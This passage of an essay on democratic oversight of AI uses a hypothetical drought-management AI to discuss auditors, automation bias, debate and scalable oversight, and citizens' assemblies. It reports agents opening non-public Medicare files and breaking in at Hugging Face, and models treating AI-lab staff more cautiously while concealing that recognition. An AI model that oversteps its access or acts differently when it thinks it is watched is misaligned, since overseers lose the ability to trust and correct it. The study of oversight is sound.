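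CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Conversations matter to oversight because documents alone can overwhelm an overseer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

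Even when an evaluator has full access, everyone else still has to rely on the evaluator's word. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of an earlier project, separate from the embedded team. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

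The access was still useful, because without it the public would have had only Anthropic's view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the model arrangement, the assembly of 150 would be in the same position as METR's readers. If the AI's plans contain secrets that only the council may see, the assembly can learn that the council disagrees with the AI, but it cannot easily judge who is right.

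Sometimes the record is misleading or missing. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give employees of AI laboratories more cautious answers. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. A council that judged the AI by how it treats council members might therefore misjudge how it treats farmers.

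### Learning of a problem in time

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September. Some trace must have survived for the company to find out, so the delay came first from failing to notice it and then from failing to pass the news on promptly. An Australian official who relied on OpenAI for information would have had nothing to act on for about three months. The case may not be unusual. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that 80 incidents showed a loss of control, including its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

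A similar delay during the drought would make the veto useless. If the council discovers in September that the AI closed the wrong canal in June, the crops will already be dead. The council can order compensation and change the rules for next year, but those powers are weaker than the veto it formally holds.

Overseers could not read every decision in advance without slowing the AI to a human pace. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions a day. Nine members reading for eight hours a day, at five minutes per decision, could read 864. If the AI had to wait for them, the country would lose much of what it wanted the AI for. Reviewing monthly statistics instead would let the AI run at full speed, but some harms become visible only as a pattern, after they have happened.

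Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, and propose moving most of the overseer's effort to before and after the action. The overseer writes an agenda that sets out rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. After the agent has acted within that agenda, the overseer inspects its logs and justifications and revises the agenda. For the drought, the council might require the agent to get its approval before cutting a region's water by more than a fifth, and to report immediately whenever two gauges on one reservoir give different readings.

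The proposal is sensible, but it depends on the council foreseeing what could go wrong. Baum and colleagues identify four kinds of failure: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. For example, the council might write a bad rule, or the AI might break a good one and hide the breach in logs that nobody reads closely. Good behaviour at each step also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes, merges and yields correctly, yet ignores its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an AI could justify each water decision while the valley slowly lost its farms.

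### How well people supervise automated decisions

Even when the right records arrive in time, people are bad at watching a machine that is usually right. Their attention drifts, and they get used to odd readings. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they plan. A democratic body would then review the case.

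Experiments since then mostly support his pessimism. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better than the human alone where the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. This counts against the council, because the main argument for the AI is that it decides better than people do. But average performance is the wrong measure of a safeguard, because a council that slightly worsens ordinary decisions could still be worth having if it stops one catastrophe.

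The crucial evidence is about what people do when the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in 45 per cent.

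A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors trained to use AI would still be misled by its errors. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for those who received sound advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

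The doctors' expertise in their task probably makes these results too optimistic for the council, whose members would understand water management less well than the system they were judging. But the council could spend a week on a single plan, hire its own hydrologists and argue among its nine members, while the doctors worked alone and under time pressure. The council would lose that advantage if it tried to read 864 decisions a day.

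### The moral crumple zone

The overseer may be blamed for failures that no overseer could have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones: Cautionary Tales in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest a failure absorbs the blame and protects the technological system. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Automation had given them little practice at this. The pilots made errors, but Elish argues that the focus on those errors drew attention away from the design of the system.

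The operator in a moral crumple zone can be partly to blame. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety operator was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to guard against operators' inattention, which is a predictable result of sitting for hours in a car that drives itself.

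The council could easily end up in the same position. If the AI's water plan ruins the valley, the government can point out that nine people had the power to veto it. The public might then dismiss the council but keep both the AI and the workload that made careful reading impossible. Baum and colleagues would hold the overseer answerable even without fault, because whoever sets the agenda had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. That seems fair if the council wrote the rules and had the time and information to write them well, but if the AI drafted them and the council had an afternoon to approve them, the council had no real opportunity to take precautions. A fair inquiry would have to examine what the council could have known and done, as well as whoever set its workload and access.

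### Judging a system more capable than the judge

More time and attention will not help if the council cannot follow the AI's reasoning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AIs argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides who has won. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the judge need not work out the answer alone. In the drought, one AI could defend the plan to cut off the valley while another attacked it, and each could point to the gauge or assumption that the other had got wrong.

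Debate works well when the judge lacks information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one, while AI judges were right 76 and 48 per cent of the time. Later that year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton and colleagues, found mixed results on tasks where the judge could see everything and lacked only skill. Debate would therefore help a council more reliably when it has not seen the reservoir data than when it has the data but cannot follow the hydrology.

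A judge's existing beliefs also affect how much debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 with the help of either two debating AIs or a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 10 per cent overall, but the gain was 15.2 per cent for people with mainstream views and only 4.7 per cent for sceptics. Council members whose families farm in the valley may likewise learn less from a good debate than members with no stake.

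*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, tests how well weaker AI models can oversee stronger ones in four games. It scores ability with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 9 per cent. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the overseers succeeded in 51.7 per cent of debates, 13.5 per cent of games of Mafia (a party game about finding hidden culprits), 10 per cent of searches for a flaw planted in computer code and 9.4 per cent of war games. Success rates fell further as the gap widened.

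A ladder of AI assistants is meant to keep the gap in capability small at each step. People check an AI slightly more capable than they are, use it to check a somewhat stronger one, and continue until they reach the system that governs. However, an error on any rung can carry through to the top. If each rung works nine times in ten, independently of the others, a ladder of five rungs works 59 per cent of the time and one of ten rungs 35 per cent. Using fewer rungs widens the gap at each, which makes each rung less likely to work. Engels and colleagues calculate the number of rungs that gives the best overall odds, but under some conditions even the best ladder fails most of the time.

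Investigators have already used AI to help with oversight. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, of another nonprofit, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The team could tell that the help was poor, but this gets harder the further the material is beyond the checker's own knowledge. A capable AI might also persuade the council to accept its view, which is a form of capture.

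### Telling a superintelligence what to do

All of this assumes that the council knows what it wants and only needs to find out whether the AI is doing it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to instruct even if it obeyed perfectly, because it would have options that people have never imagined and that fit badly with human concepts. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so Conitzer imagines humans who faithfully serve ants.

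In his first story the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease strikes the colonies, they do nothing, because nobody told them to study medicine. In another, the humans enjoy killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed more on vast farms in order to kill them. The ants cannot object, because they have no concept of a farm. Humans who may only give advice do little better, since they cannot explain infection to an ant. If the humans may take only actions that the ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal.

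The council would face similar choices. It could forbid any measure its members do not understand, which resembles the rule about recognisable actions. That would prevent the equivalent of anteater farms, but it could rule out the discoveries people wanted from the AI. Or it could let the AI work out what people would want if they understood more. In Conitzer's last version, humans set up a council to decide what the ants would want, and its members disagree about how to interpret the ants. The ants have no say, and the outcome depends on the members' own theories.

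The comparison may exaggerate the problem. People can learn, ask questions and follow an explanation, and Conitzer himself suggests that many proposals for controlling AI tacitly assume the gap between AI and us is smaller than the gap between us and ants. The drought plan would probably cause little trouble of this kind, since people already understand water, harvests and fair shares. The trouble would begin if the AI proposed to end droughts altogether by a method it could not explain even to the council's own hydrologists. The nine members would then have to accept a plan they could not assess, or refuse it and let the droughts continue.

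## How a community deliberates and what its verdict can bind

Whether to accept a plan that nobody can fully assess depends partly on how much risk people are willing to bear, and the council's nine members have no special knowledge of that. In the model arrangement, the assembly of 150 makes that judgement. Governments have held hundreds of citizens' assemblies, on subjects from abortion to climate policy. Only an assembly's members vote on the result, but other people can influence it at every step.

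### From the question to the vote

Whoever writes the question for a deliberation can rule out an answer without having to persuade anybody. President Emmanuel Macron asked France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent by 2030, compared with 1990, in a spirit of social justice. Members could argue about the means, but the question fixed the target. In the drought, "How should we compensate the valley?" assumes that the valley will lose its water. Organisers could let members amend the question, and that right should last beyond the first weekend, because members will not know what is wrong with the question until they have studied the subject.

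Organisers usually begin the lottery by inviting thousands of people at random. Most decline, so a second draw among the volunteers picks a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. The organisers choose these traits, and volunteers may differ in other ways from the people who declined. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that an AI would facilitate, and AI sceptics were especially unwilling. If an AI facilitated the assembly that sets limits on AI, the people most inclined to limit it might not take part.

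Even a fair lottery can miss the people with the most at stake. If those people all live in one valley and make up one citizen in 200, a random assembly of 150 has a 47 per cent chance of including none of them (0.995 to the power of 150). Organisers can reserve seats for the valley, but then they are deciding how much a larger stake should count. They can guard against a rigged draw by publishing many possible panels that all meet the quotas and picking one in public with numbered balls. That precaution matters more if the AI keeps the population register.

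Members then hear from experts, and whoever picks the experts has a great deal of influence. DemNext warns in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* that a handful of private firms hold most of the expertise on AI. Kevin Frazier's proposal in Tech Policy Press, *Earning a social license for transformative AI*, carries this risk. A council of 100 representative Americans would serve for two years and, after a three-month briefing, choose three constitutions for AI models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably help vet the training materials, but AI experts in government and industry would compile them, so the industry would help teach the people who choose its rules.

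An assembly can decide some questions with little expertise, despite critics' objection that ordinary people lack it. In the drought, members don't need to calculate how fast a reservoir empties to say whether the capital should ration water for its gardens before the valley loses its crops, but they do need a reliable figure for the reservoir. Organisers can let opposing sides nominate witnesses and let members call their own, but extra witnesses add little if they all rely on the AI's gauges.

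Discussion mostly takes place in small groups, where a facilitator draws out quiet members and restrains talkative ones. Facilitators can bias the discussion by choosing whom to call on or what to write on the board, and confident speakers can bias it too. Sponsors often hire an outside organisation to run the process. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) compares such organisations to vendors of election systems. They have less stake in the result than the sponsor's own staff, but they also want the sponsor to hire them again.

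Whoever drafts the text can change its force by writing "should" where members meant "must". In France, lawyers helped members turn their ideas into legal language. Frazier's council would select from constitutions that came partly from the AI companies, rather than draft its own. That is quicker, but members could not choose a rule that none of the drafters wanted.

The order of voting can decide the outcome. Suppose the assembly has three ways to handle the drought: cut off the valley, ration everybody equally, or buy water from abroad at great expense. Fifty members prefer them in that order. Another fifty prefer rationing, then buying, then cutting off the valley. The last fifty prefer buying, then cutting off the valley, then rationing. Cutting off the valley beats rationing by 100 votes to 50, rationing beats buying by 100 to 50, and buying beats cutting off the valley by 100 to 50.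 If the chair puts two options to a vote and then the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins. Discussion can make such cycles of majorities less likely if members come to see the options along a single scale, for instance from cheap to fair. Publishing the voting method before anyone knows the members' preferences also makes it harder to exploit a cycle.

### What happens to the verdict

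The French convention had 150 members, met over seven weekends and produced 149 proposals. Macron had promised to send them "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. He immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened others. Antoine Vergne, a campaigner for assemblies, claims in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* that more than 60 per cent of the proposals took effect. Any such count depends heavily on whether weakened measures are included, as it does for the recommendations that Meta says it has adopted. But in early 2021 the members gave the government only 3.3 out of 10 for its use of their work.

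Other governments have put the verdict to the voters. In 2017 Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended removing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and about 66 per cent of voters agreed the next year. In 2004 an assembly of 160 in British Columbia, Canada, proposed a new voting system. It won 58 per cent in a referendum, but the government had set the threshold at 60, so the old system stayed. On Wikipedia, volunteers from the community that reaches a verdict also carry it out, whereas a citizens' assembly normally disbands and leaves the work to officials who may dislike the result. Partly for this reason, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* urges researchers to focus less on temporary assemblies and more on enduring publics, which still exist when a government breaks a promise.

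Ovadya and colleagues sort these possibilities into "Democracy Levels", modeled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The levels measure how much power a company or government has passed to a public process. The drought examples are illustrations.

| Level | What the public process does | In the drought |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The government writes the AI's mandate alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The assembly recommends a mandate, and the government uses what it likes |
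| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand | The assembly's mandate applies unless the government gives a reason from an agreed list |
| L3 | Binds the authority, if the decision is feasible and within the question set | The government has no veto |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, and binds | The assembly meets whenever reservoirs fall below 40 per cent |
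| L5 | Decides when and how to use public processes | The assembly can change its own agenda and rules |

A sponsor at L1 can let a recommendation lapse by doing nothing, while at L2 it has to refuse openly, for a reason it agreed to in advance. Macron's promise came close to L2, but because no grounds for refusal were agreed, the convention worked at L1 in practice. The same body can be at different levels for different subjects. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for individual posts and L1 for policy, and note that Meta never designed it to represent the public.

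A higher level is not always better, because a binding vote can lock in a bad decision when members know little about the subject or the lottery that chose them was poor. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask whether a process is informed, representative and hard to manipulate, whether the authority can technically and legally bind itself, and whether outsiders will notice if it breaks its word.

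The assembly in the model arrangement operates at least at L3, since its mandate binds the AI. But L3 has an exception for decisions that turn out to be infeasible, so if the AI judges feasibility, it can veto anything by reporting that there isn't enough water. The AI also gains discretion if members vote that regions must share losses "fairly", because it then works out what fairness requires, which is roughly what a government does with advice at L1. To bind the AI in practice, the assembly would need to write rules that someone can check, such as a maximum cut for any region, and have someone other than the AI rule on feasibility.

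### Public input at the AI companies

The closest precedent for a public mandate is a 2023 experiment. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans to propose and evaluate principles for an AI to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It then compared this model with one that followed principles from its own staff. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the public's version gave less biased answers in some areas. She takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. A single comparison is weak evidence for that, and a low bias score does not show that the model behaves as those 1,000 people wanted.

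According to Ovadya and colleagues, one clause from the exercise later helped train a model that Anthropic released, so they describe the exercise as arguably a step from L0 to L1. It would have reached L2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles, and L3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them. Anthropic has done neither. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which a small internal team wrote with input from the model and a few outside experts. In 2025 it surveyed nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries through an AI interviewer about how they use AI and what they hope for from it, but the users did not discuss anything with one another.

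Critics call this kind of exercise market research. Obsolete applies the phrase to the work with the 1,000 Americans, because the company alone decided whether and how to use the answers. The criticism fits any process at L1, whatever the sponsor's motives, but not one at L2, where the company would have to justify ignoring the answers. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies have reasons to go further, since sharing power may harm them less than an antitrust case or a collapse of public trust. But a company that decides what to ask and when can avoid a question if it expects an unwelcome answer.

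If the company kept choosing the question, as Macron did, even a binding verdict would not give the public the say that Obsolete wants over whether to build AI at all. Amodei said in February 2026 that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are too slow. Their slowness may be a reason not to send each revision through parliament, but it is a weaker reason to leave the public out of a document that Anthropic itself took years to revise.

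Meta has run the largest discussions. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, who discussed harassment in its virtual reality platform in small online groups. There were about 200 people per country, enough for a rough national picture. Two more Community Forums, in 2023 and 2024, each brought together over 1,000 people from several countries to discuss generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. The forums only informed Meta's policies, so Ovadya and colleagues rate them L1. Landemore wants Meta to turn them into a standing global institution. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn from experience in the United States and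 Singapore that online platforms can attract many participants and still give them no influence unless an institution commits to the results.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme of 2023 funded 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. Moats and Ganguly interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025) and found that the projects shared assumptions that were seldom stated. They would like to see other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. In August 2025 OpenAI said it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and had changed parts of the Model Spec, its document on that subject, where their views differed from its own, but the company still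 chose which changes to make.

The Collective Intelligence Project also ran an exercise with OpenAI, starting with a survey of 1,000 Americans. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says nobody wanted OpenAI to adjust one system for everyone behind closed doors, and that people wanted the company to be more accountable to its users. A survey cannot bring about those changes by itself. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested adding a citizens' assembly to OpenAI's appointed board or replacing the board with one, as Landemore describes for Democracy Without Borders. An assembly might still have faced the staff revolt that defeated the directors in 2023, though employees might find it more awkward to defy a cross-section of the public.

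### The Habermas Machine

Some researchers want AI to help run the discussion. The Habermas Machine, built by a team at Google DeepMind, drafts statements that people who disagree can accept. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who tied the legitimacy of laws to free and equal discussion. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model proposes many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and gives the group the winning statements. Members rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system then writes a revised version. A full round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

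*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that the experiments of April and May 2023 involved 5,734 UK residents. Participants rated the AI's statements higher than those written by human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements. That lead is modest, and speed may matter more, since the AI needed seconds and the human mediators several minutes. Groups also ended less divided than they began. The builders had trained the system on volunteers from an online platform, who included too few people over 65, but it did about as well with a sample that matched the UK population.

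The revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more than proportionate weight, yet support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones. Both can happen because a dissenter may see her objection in the final text even as opinion shifts toward the majority. In the drought, a sentence acknowledging the valley's losses might make it easier for everyone else to approve those losses.

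Some critics think the system has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández adds that the designers' choices of training data, target and method of counting all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The participants also never spoke to one another, and the system did not check their facts. This may matter little for small groups trying to agree on a text, but an assembly that must ask a region to give up its water might need the trust that people build face to face.

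An AI that drafts for an assembly could also steer its verdict without writing anything false. If all the candidate statements accept that the valley must lose its water, ranking them cannot produce one that does not. The AI's predictions of how members would rank the statements may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language. Organisers could reduce these risks by showing members their predicted rankings and letting them correct errors and submit their own statements. The governing AI should not do the drafting. A rival company's model would be better, but models from different companies may lean the same way. Landemore cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which polls people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular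 or individualist than those of any society in the survey.

The risk grows with scale, which is what many people want from the technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects AI synthesis to let tens of thousands of people take part while keeping the structure of small groups. The Habermas Machine's original groups had at most five members, so its builders suggest working in layers, finding common ground first at each table, then within each cluster of tables, then among the clusters. Layers make the process easier to inspect but can distort the result. Suppose 125 people sit at 25 tables of five, the tables form five clusters, and a simple majority decides at each layer. A faction could then win with three people at each of three tables in each of three clusters, which is 27 people, or 22 per cent. It would need luck or control of the seating plan, so the organisers should seat people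 at random and publish the statement from every table. The Habermas Machine looks for wide agreement rather than a bare majority, which should also make it harder for a faction to win.

Later work addresses the limits of human attention. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator doesn't reduce the work for participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. The project therefore has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace citizens with algorithmic versions of them. Correctly predicting a citizen's opinion on Monday does not show what she would have thought after hearing a farmer on Tuesday, and much of the reason for holding an assembly is to let people change their minds in this way.

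### Slow assemblies and fast decisions

The French convention took about nine months, so an assembly could not rule on an AI's daily decisions and would have to set general rules for it instead. DemNext's *AI governance* defends the delay, arguing that deliberation may slow things down just enough to make decisions legitimate and safe. Ovadya and colleagues think better methods could make deliberation faster. Neither answer helps in an emergency, such as a dam about to burst, when there is no time to deliberate.

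It is better to give assemblies only the work that suits them. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to setting values and acceptable risks, which is rarely urgent, and to judging afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which needs speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Officials have to act in an emergency, but an assembly can decide beforehand what they may do.

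In the drought, the assembly could decide in a wet year that no region may lose more than a third of its water without a public hearing. The AI and the council would work within that limit when the rain failed. Afterwards, hydrologists would establish what went wrong, and the assembly would decide whether the council had behaved acceptably. The limit is the weak point of this arrangement. If the assembly sets it too low, the capital may run out of water, and if it allows exceptions for emergencies, someone has to declare them. Declaring an emergency would become the most valuable power in the system, so neither the AI nor the council should hold it alone.

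### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Assemblies so far have mostly advised existing governments, but Landemore and Tang want one to operate between rival governments and companies. Three years earlier, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had argued for using random selection to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. They pointed to the Conference on the Future of Europe, which had four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject. In 2026 the campaign Citizens' Track on AI published a white paper, sent recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance and began designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

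Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, start from the calls by Amodei and Altman in September to slow down. They argue that the race will continue even if the heads of the companies agree, because companies compete with one another and the United States competes with China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against regulating the race between companies. Many people conclude that only a global regulator with the power to punish could stop both.

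Landemore and Tang think this misreads the problem, which they compare to the "stag hunt" in a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their places. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but the stag would then escape. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and takes a hare only after losing trust in the others. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the temporary lead that one company or country gains by racing on.

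Trust could be enough to make a country slow down, as in this invented example. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 100 to each of two countries, racing is worth 60 whatever the other does, and slowing down while the other races is worth nothing. A country that is 50 per cent confident that its rival will slow down expects 50 from slowing down and 60 from racing, so it races. At 70 per cent confidence it expects 70 from slowing down, so it slows down without any threat. But if racing while the rival slows down is worth 150, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth more whatever the rival does, and proof that the rival has slowed down raises the value a country expects from racing.

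The argument therefore depends on the value of a lead, which depends on the danger. Suppose a lead is worth 150 if all goes well and minus 1,000 if it ends in catastrophe. A leader would then prefer the shared slowdown once the chance of catastrophe passed about 4 per cent. A more reckless leader who valued catastrophe at zero would prefer it only above 33 per cent. If both believed Christiano's estimate of 15 per cent over three years, the first would be in a stag hunt and the second in a prisoner's dilemma, where no witness's reassurance could persuade the second to slow down.

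For leaders of the first kind, Landemore and Tang say assurance needs verification and a witness all sides find credible. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could supply some of this verification. But evaluators who work by arrangement with the companies, and judge them by the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

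The assembly would be independent but would have no technical skill. Its members could not tell from a visit to a data centre whether a company had slowed down, so they would depend on inspectors. Their role would be to choose and question those inspectors, which they could do without a stake in the answer. Chinese and American officials would each want to know who had run the lottery in the other country, and whether the members chosen there could speak freely when they got home. Allocating seats by population would give China about 26 of 150 members and the United States about six, which American officials might not accept as neutral.

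Landemore's essay of August 2026 describes a way to start sooner, in three tiers. The AI companies would first use their products to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. Online discussions with AI facilitators would then test the draft. Finally, national assemblies and a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, could ratify, amend or replace it. The first tier gives the companies control of the question, the recruitment, the drafting and the counting. Landemore accepts that the resulting document would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That reply holds only if the later tiers happen, and the companies would have less reason to pay for them once they had a document to point to.

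The finished constitution would not bind anyone in court. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has gained influence over decades because others can cite it against them. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. The constitution would then rely on pressure as well as assurance, and governments or companies would have to be willing to apply that pressure.

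The case for a witness may be stronger inside a single country, where the assembly already exists and nobody has to run a lottery in a rival's territory. In the drought, each region might accept its cut if it were sure the others were keeping to theirs, but secretly pump groundwater if it were not. An assembly with members from every region could watch the gauges for all of them. It would need gauges the AI could not alter and people who know how to read them.

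## Wikipedia as a working system of moderators and community rule

Wikipedia is the largest working example of trusted overseers who answer to a community that governs by discussion. Volunteers write the encyclopedia and most of its rules, and its more than 300 language editions largely run themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit, owns the servers and seldom intervenes. Anyone can check the volunteers' work, because the site keeps old versions of each article and shows which account made each change.

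### How administrators gain and lose the role

Wikipedia's administrators are volunteer editors who can also delete pages, lock them against changes and block people from editing. They have no special say over what an article should contain, and Wikipedia's administrators page forbids them to use these tools to gain an advantage in a dispute. If an administrator is arguing with another editor over an article about a war, an uninvolved administrator should decide whether to block anyone.

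From 2003 to 2024 the English Wikipedia had only one way of choosing administrators. A candidate applied on a public page, and for about a week other editors could ask questions and give reasons for or against. A bureaucrat, meaning an editor with the power to grant the role, then judged whether there was consensus. Candidates with over 75 per cent support normally passed, those under 65 per cent normally failed, and bureaucrats decided the cases in between. Public reasons help people choose well, but the process also lets strangers pick over years of a candidate's work, which some good editors want to avoid.

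Candidates can now choose a secret ballot instead. According to Wikipedia's administrator election page, editors held a trial in October 2024 and made the elections permanent in early 2025, to be held every five months. Under the rules on Wikipedia's July 2025 administrator elections page, a candidate needs 70 per cent support, excluding abstentions, and at least 20 votes in favour. Twenty votes for and eight against would be enough, even if 500 people abstained. Three scrutineers check the ballots before anyone sees the result. The Signpost (2026), the volunteers' own newspaper, reported that in May 2026 all the winners had between 80 and 90 per cent approval and two candidates lost.

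Since late 2024, ordinary editors on the English edition have also been able to start a recall. If 25 established editors sign a petition within a month, the administrator has 30 days to stand again. According to Wikipedia's administrator recall page, the administrator then needs 60 per cent support, which is less than a newcomer needs. The lower threshold gives some protection to administrators who have made enemies by enforcing the rules. Even so, recall makes it easier to remove an overseer than a two-thirds vote for dismissal would, because just over 40 per cent of voters are enough. Under the same rule, a council that had halted a popular AI might be voted out.

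### The offices above the administrators

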